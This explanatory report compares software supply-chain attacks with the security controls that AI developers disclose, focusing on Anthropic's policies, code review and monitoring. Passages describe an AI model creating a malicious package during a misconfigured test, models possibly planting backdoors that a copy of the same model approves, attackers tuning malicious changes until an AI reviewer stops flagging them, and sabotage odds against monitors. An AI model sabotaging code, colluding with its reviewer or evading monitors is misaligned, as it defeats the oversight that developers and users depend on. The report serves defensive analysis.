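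### When the attacker is a model

Malicious packages may now come from AI models. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had created a malicious PyPI package during a misconfigured evaluation, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

Provenance checks and pinned digests work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Defences that depend on a contributor's reputation may be less effective against AI agents. Jia Tan spent over two years earning trust on one project, but an AI agent could send useful patches to hundreds of projects at once. A second review also offers less protection if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, since both may have the same backdoor or the same goals.

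### Cases against controls

The table shows what each control would have done if the project and its users had fully adopted it, which they usually hadn't. "Stops" means the control would have blocked the attack, and "exposes" means it would have produced evidence of tampering for someone to investigate. A company that uses the software makes the deployment check.

| Case | Pinned digests | Provenance check | Isolated build | Second review | Independent rebuild | Deployment check |
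|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Misses | Misses | Might stop | Misses | Exposes | Misses |
| XZ Utils | Misses | Stops, if it requires a build from the repository | Stops, if it starts from the repository | Might expose | Exposes, if it starts from the repository | Misses |
| PyTorch nightly | Stops | Stops | Misses | Misses | Exposes | Might stop |
| Ultralytics, first round | Stops | Misses | Stops | Misses | Exposes | Might stop |
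| Ultralytics, second round | Stops | Stops | Misses | Misses | Exposes | Might stop |
| LiteLLM | Stops | Stops | Might stop | Misses | Exposes | Misses |

Pinned digests protect only users who don't update while the malicious version is available. That was easy for LiteLLM's users, who had to avoid updating for less than three hours, but Orion's customers would have had to go without updates for months.

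The deployment check performs badly because a company's own build system can include a malicious package in an image that meets every rule. The check might have helped in the PyTorch and Ultralytics attacks if the company had also blocked unknown programs. LiteLLM's malware was Python code, which allowlisting tools usually don't check.

Independent rebuilding does best in the table but is the hardest to use. So few PyPI packages rebuild identically that a mismatch caused by an attacker would have been one among thousands of harmless ones. Someone would also have had to rebuild the package and investigate the mismatch before users installed it.

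Second review does worst, but it may still be useful. In four of the five cases, the attackers kept their code out of the project's repository altogether, and in the fifth, Jia Tan kept the activating script out. They may have done so because they expected reviewers to notice. Without review, they could have added the code to the repository, and an independent rebuild would then have reproduced the backdoor.

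### Attacks that passed valid signatures

Malicious code had valid signatures or attestations in the SolarWinds, XZ Utils and first Ultralytics attacks. There is no sign that the attackers forged a signature or stole a signing key in any of them. SolarWinds unknowingly signed a backdoored update, Jia Tan had authority to sign XZ releases, and Ultralytics' compromised workflow produced attestations as usual. The attackers in the LiteLLM and second Ultralytics attacks used genuine upload tokens, and the creator of the false torchtriton package was the first to register that name on PyPI.

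A developer that accepts any validly signed package would therefore have accepted the malicious code in the three signed cases. Checking how each release was built, as well as who signed it, would have been safer. For XZ, that means rejecting an archive that a maintainer assembled by hand. This check would still not have caught the SolarWinds backdoor or the first Ultralytics releases, because both came from the expected build system.

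### Limits of the evidence

These are the attacks that people discovered, often because the attackers made mistakes. The XZ backdoor might have lasted much longer if it had run faster, as might the LiteLLM malware if it had not crashed machines.

Judgements about what a control would have done are also uncertain, because attackers adapt to the defences they find. Many details come from the affected organisations, which have reasons to make an incident look small. The disagreement over how long LiteLLM's malicious versions were available shows why a registry's independent records are useful.

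None of the five reports describes an attack on a frontier developer's own training pipeline. The PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks reached AI developers' tools, but the attackers wanted credentials or computing power and didn't alter a training dataset or replace a checkpoint. The case for signed training manifests and checkpoints therefore still rests on experiments and comparisons with ordinary software.

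## What frontier developers say they have put in place

Reports of real attacks reveal little about how frontier developers protect their own training, so most public information comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a good deal since July 2023, when its *Frontier model security* urged AI laboratories to stop giving anyone permanent access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. In later policies and reports, Anthropic covers most of the controls described so far and admits several gaps.

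### One clause with two wordings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, sorted security measures into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. The ASL-3 standard required enough security to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Its "lifecycle security" component was meant to keep compromised components out of development and ensure that "only trusted code and hardware is used". Anthropic expected to do this with a combination of six measures, including software inventory, artifact integrity, "binary authorization" and hardware procurement.

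Later that month, Anthropic applied the standard to its new model, Claude Opus 4, and described its controls in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An appendix presents the standard as a full quotation from version 2.2, but has "binary allowlisting" where the policy has "binary authorization".

Allowlisting usually covers staff devices such as laptops, while binary authorisation usually covers jobs on a company's servers. If a thief used an engineer's account to start a job on the training cluster to copy checkpoints, allowlisting on the engineer's laptop would not affect the job, but binary authorisation could refuse it because nobody had reviewed the code.

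The ASL-3 report doesn't explain the change in wording, which may be an editing slip or a correction to match the control Anthropic had. The second wording fits the rest of the report, which describes allowlisting on Anthropic's devices. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, also calls allowlisting an endpoint control, meaning one for staff devices. Anthropic may also check jobs on its servers, perhaps in its build pipeline, but the report doesn't describe such a check.

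### The controls Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls to meet the standard. The table compares its description of these controls with the six measures in the policy.

| Measure in the policy | What the ASL-3 report describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | Scanning of dependencies | Whether a complete inventory exists |
| Supply chain security | Verification of packages | Which packages this covers |
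| Artifact integrity | A build pipeline that verifies signatures and uses SLSA | The SLSA level, and whether datasets and checkpoints have signatures |
| Binary authorisation | Allowlisting on staff devices | Whether servers check a job's code before it starts |
| Hardware procurement | Buying from a restricted list of vetted vendors | Whether this covers accelerators, and what inspection follows |
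| Secure research development | Signed commits, extra reviews and named owners for some code | Whether these rules cover experiments |

Anthropic requires signed commits for repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, which may be a small part of its code. It mentions its vetted hardware vendors in the same sentence as its laptop settings, so the vetting may apply mainly to staff devices.

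At the time, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent that the policy expected. Anthropic therefore put a fair amount of its resources into security, but the figure does not show how many of these employees worked on code integrity or hardware.

According to the Anthropic report, an employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, but called these limits preliminary.

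The standard covered criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not some of the most dangerous attackers, namely states that specifically target Anthropic and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover an engineer who works on the weights, although that engineer would be well placed to replace a checkpoint. The rule requiring a second person's approval still gave some protection.

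The ASL-3 security test was also about theft. Anthropic considered compromised libraries and build tools, but mainly as ways to steal the weights, so the test did not measure protection against tampering.

### A more flexible policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, calls the earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". The latest version of the policy found for this report, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but says the specific measures may change. It also promises either to keep its practices consistent with what its Risk Reports describe or to report noteworthy changes.

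A fixed list can force a company to keep a control after a better one becomes available, so Anthropic's complaint is reasonable. But outsiders could check Anthropic's reports against the old list item by item, which they can't do with a general promise.

Anthropic's February report describes ten notable controls for securing model weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second person, and allowlisting on employee devices. The list doesn't include vetted hardware vendors, signed commits or SLSA. Anthropic may well use all three, since it presents the list as a selection.

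Anthropic says that "only pre-approved software" can run on employee devices. It doesn't say how the rule applies to Python scripts, which allowlisting tools often ignore.

### Gaps that Anthropic has admitted

The February report acknowledges that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more security investment than Anthropic had made. The 2025 report had already listed "exceptions and bypasses" to the company's controls as something to reduce, but did not say how many there were.

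Anthropic says that automatic filters check much of its training data, but not all, and that staff inspect samples by hand. It expects this to catch most crude attempts to insert harmful material, but says it can't rule out poisoning. It adds that a skilled attacker's poisoned data might include detailed instructions for evading the company's other defences.

In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) said it had also scanned a sample of the data used in later training. The scan looked for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The data may have been clean, but a scan that can't detect subtle poisoning would have given the same result.

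Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. According to a security-focused reading, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that it had earlier missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The title of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the scale.

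The filters limit misuse of a finished model and don't protect its development. The gap is still relevant because it shows a company can honestly describe a control without knowing that it is switched off somewhere. The same could happen to a signature check or an allowlist.

Problems can also arise at a supplier. The evaluation in which Mythos 5 produced a malicious package was one of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes them to a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment that gave the models internet access. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, which made the network settings even more important.

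### Goals for 2027

Anthropic aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, which would better protect its systems against attacks on model weights and training. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because it is building its own data centres and running more software directly on physical servers. Hardware procurement will probably matter more as a result, since Anthropic will have to do some checks that a cloud provider might otherwise do.

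Anthropic also wants to have comprehensive central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027. It plans to have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. These records could serve much the same purpose as an asset inventory and training manifests. This was still a goal in October 2026, so Anthropic's existing records were probably incomplete or scattered.

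Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The check could reveal that someone had replaced the model after training, but not that someone had poisoned its training data. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the text that passes between its models and internal systems, and the signatures have caught one harmless fault.

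In another project, Anthropic built trial environments to measure how extreme security would affect research productivity, but did not focus on matching physical protections. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". However, answering requests in isolation is probably easier than doing all research that way.

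Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments" and that it will openly grade its progress. It has already postponed the first phase of the isolation project from May to September so that staff could work on general security improvements.

### How Google's disclosures compare

In its accounts of its internal controls, Google describes company-wide systems but doesn't say whether those systems cover the training runs of its largest models. In the table, "not disclosed" means that the company doesn't give the information in the accounts discussed here. The company may still have the control.

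| Subject | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Review of code by a second person | Stated, for code entering shared codebases | Stated, as the default |
| Signed build records | Partly stated: uses SLSA, but gives no level | Stated: the central build system signs them |
| Check of a job's code before it starts | Not disclosed | Stated, with rules that vary by service |
| Allowlisting on staff devices | Stated | Stated, with a voting system for new programs |
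| Treatment of experimental code | Partly stated: less consistent review than for security code | Partly stated: unspecified alternatives for some code |
| Number of exceptions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The table covers only two companies, so it is no guide to what OpenAI, Meta or other developers have disclosed.

Google explains its server checks in far more detail than Anthropic does, while Anthropic says more about access to weights and weaknesses in its own monitoring. Neither company gives outsiders enough information to tell whether every job that trains its best model runs reviewed code.

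### When a model writes the code

Second review was designed for code that people write, but Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the August Risk Report attributes a "large majority" of the code merged into production codebases to Claude.

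In 2025, Anthropic also used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to changes that were already approved. Anthropic said it did this to maintain productivity. By February 2026, it required a manual review before any code entered a shared codebase. Claude also reviewed the code automatically but could not block it. A later Anthropic risk report lists AI-assisted reviews under "blocking interventions", so Claude may now be able to block changes.

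How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose a person misses 30 per cent of backdoors and Claude misses 20 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 6 per cent. If Claude misses only backdoors that the person also misses, both will miss 20 per cent. If Claude planted the backdoors on purpose, a copy of Claude might approve every one, and 30 per cent would get through, the same as if the person had reviewed alone.

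An outside attacker could also prepare for an AI reviewer by showing a malicious change to a public version of Claude and rewriting the change until Claude no longer flagged it. They couldn't rehearse this way with a particular employee. The rehearsal would be less effective if Anthropic's reviewer used a different model or had more information about the surrounding code.

Human review is also limited because Claude can write code faster than people can read it. If a team merges four times as much code and spends the same time on reviews, each line gets a quarter of the review time. The February report describes a similar problem with commands that Claude proposes to run on an employee's machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, usually shows the employee any command that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to disguise a command, probably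 because the commands are almost always harmless, so people stop paying attention. Most users also approve Claude's code edits automatically.

Automatic approval could leave a gap in the two-person rule. Under SLSA's strictest rules, code that an AI agent submits itself normally needs two human reviewers. If an engineer submits Claude's code under their own name, the engineer counts as the first reviewer, and the rules require only one more. But if the engineer accepted Claude's edits without reading them closely, the second reviewer may be the first person to read the code carefully.

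Anthropic mainly argues that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to attempt serious sabotage and would struggle to hide it. It found no sign of consistent dangerous goals, and thinks that catching even a small share of attempts would be enough, because it could then look for the rest. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, there is a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. This reasoning works well for a model that attempts sabotage repeatedly, but is much less reassuring for an attacker who needs to get only one change through.

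Anthropic also has a Claude model monitor employees' coding sessions. For more than 90 per cent of employees, the monitor examines at least 10 per cent of code edits and commands. In one test, it caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks. In real use, it flags about 10,000 items a week, which other Claude models filter and summarise. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic has not tested this process from start to finish, and some internal uses of Claude have no such monitoring.

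Banerjee and Aarne and the Security Level 5 draft also take the risk from AI-written code seriously, and both treat AI agents as possible insiders. The draft's compromise is to confine unreviewed AI-written experiments. This could suit Anthropic too, with people concentrating on code that touches weights, training data or security systems, and Claude checking the rest.

### What outsiders have been able to check

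Anthropic has several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. Both involve checks by outsiders, but the public can't tell from a certificate alone whether the company signs its checkpoints or inspects its accelerators.

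Auditors also examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls. Anthropic says the auditors made important suggestions but does not say what they were. Under the 2025 policy, auditors were expected to test a sample of the controls in practice as well as review their design. The ASL-3 report describes plans for further audits and simulated attacks but gives no results that a reader could use to judge the controls.

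METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has had more access to Anthropic's reasoning about risk. For Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), METR and an internal Anthropic team saw the redacted passages and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the February 2026 report using an unpublished supplement. METR noted that Anthropic's conclusion about its models' research abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. This scrutiny is useful, but the section METR reviewed covered automated research, not the security of builds or hardware.

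The public version of the February report omits one whole appendix and part of the description of the two-person rule, both for public safety. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a control could help an attacker evade it. Anthropic promises to mark each redaction and tries to give a short reason for it.

Anthropic's current policy requires outside review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. Reviewers would then see almost the whole report and publish their opinion, including on the redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at other times. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and would like it to request one next time. An outside firm separately checks each year whether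 Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its security works.

Anthropic also had Claude review the August report. The Next Web says that, for the review, an instance of Mythos 5 had access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and compares this to asking Claude to "mark the homework". Claude could check the report's claims against records that outsiders never see. But readers have to trust both the model and the company that trained it, so its review can't replace an independent one.

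thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the policy depends on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. Anthropic's staff provide a partial check. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Reports, and Anthropic says it won't use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. A plainly false claim would therefore be risky to publish, although most of those employees probably couldn't tell whether a particular server check works.

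Anthropic has committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than external evaluators usually get. If that access includes security systems, the evaluators could pick a recent training job at random and ask to see the review of its code, the signatures on its data and any exceptions that applied.
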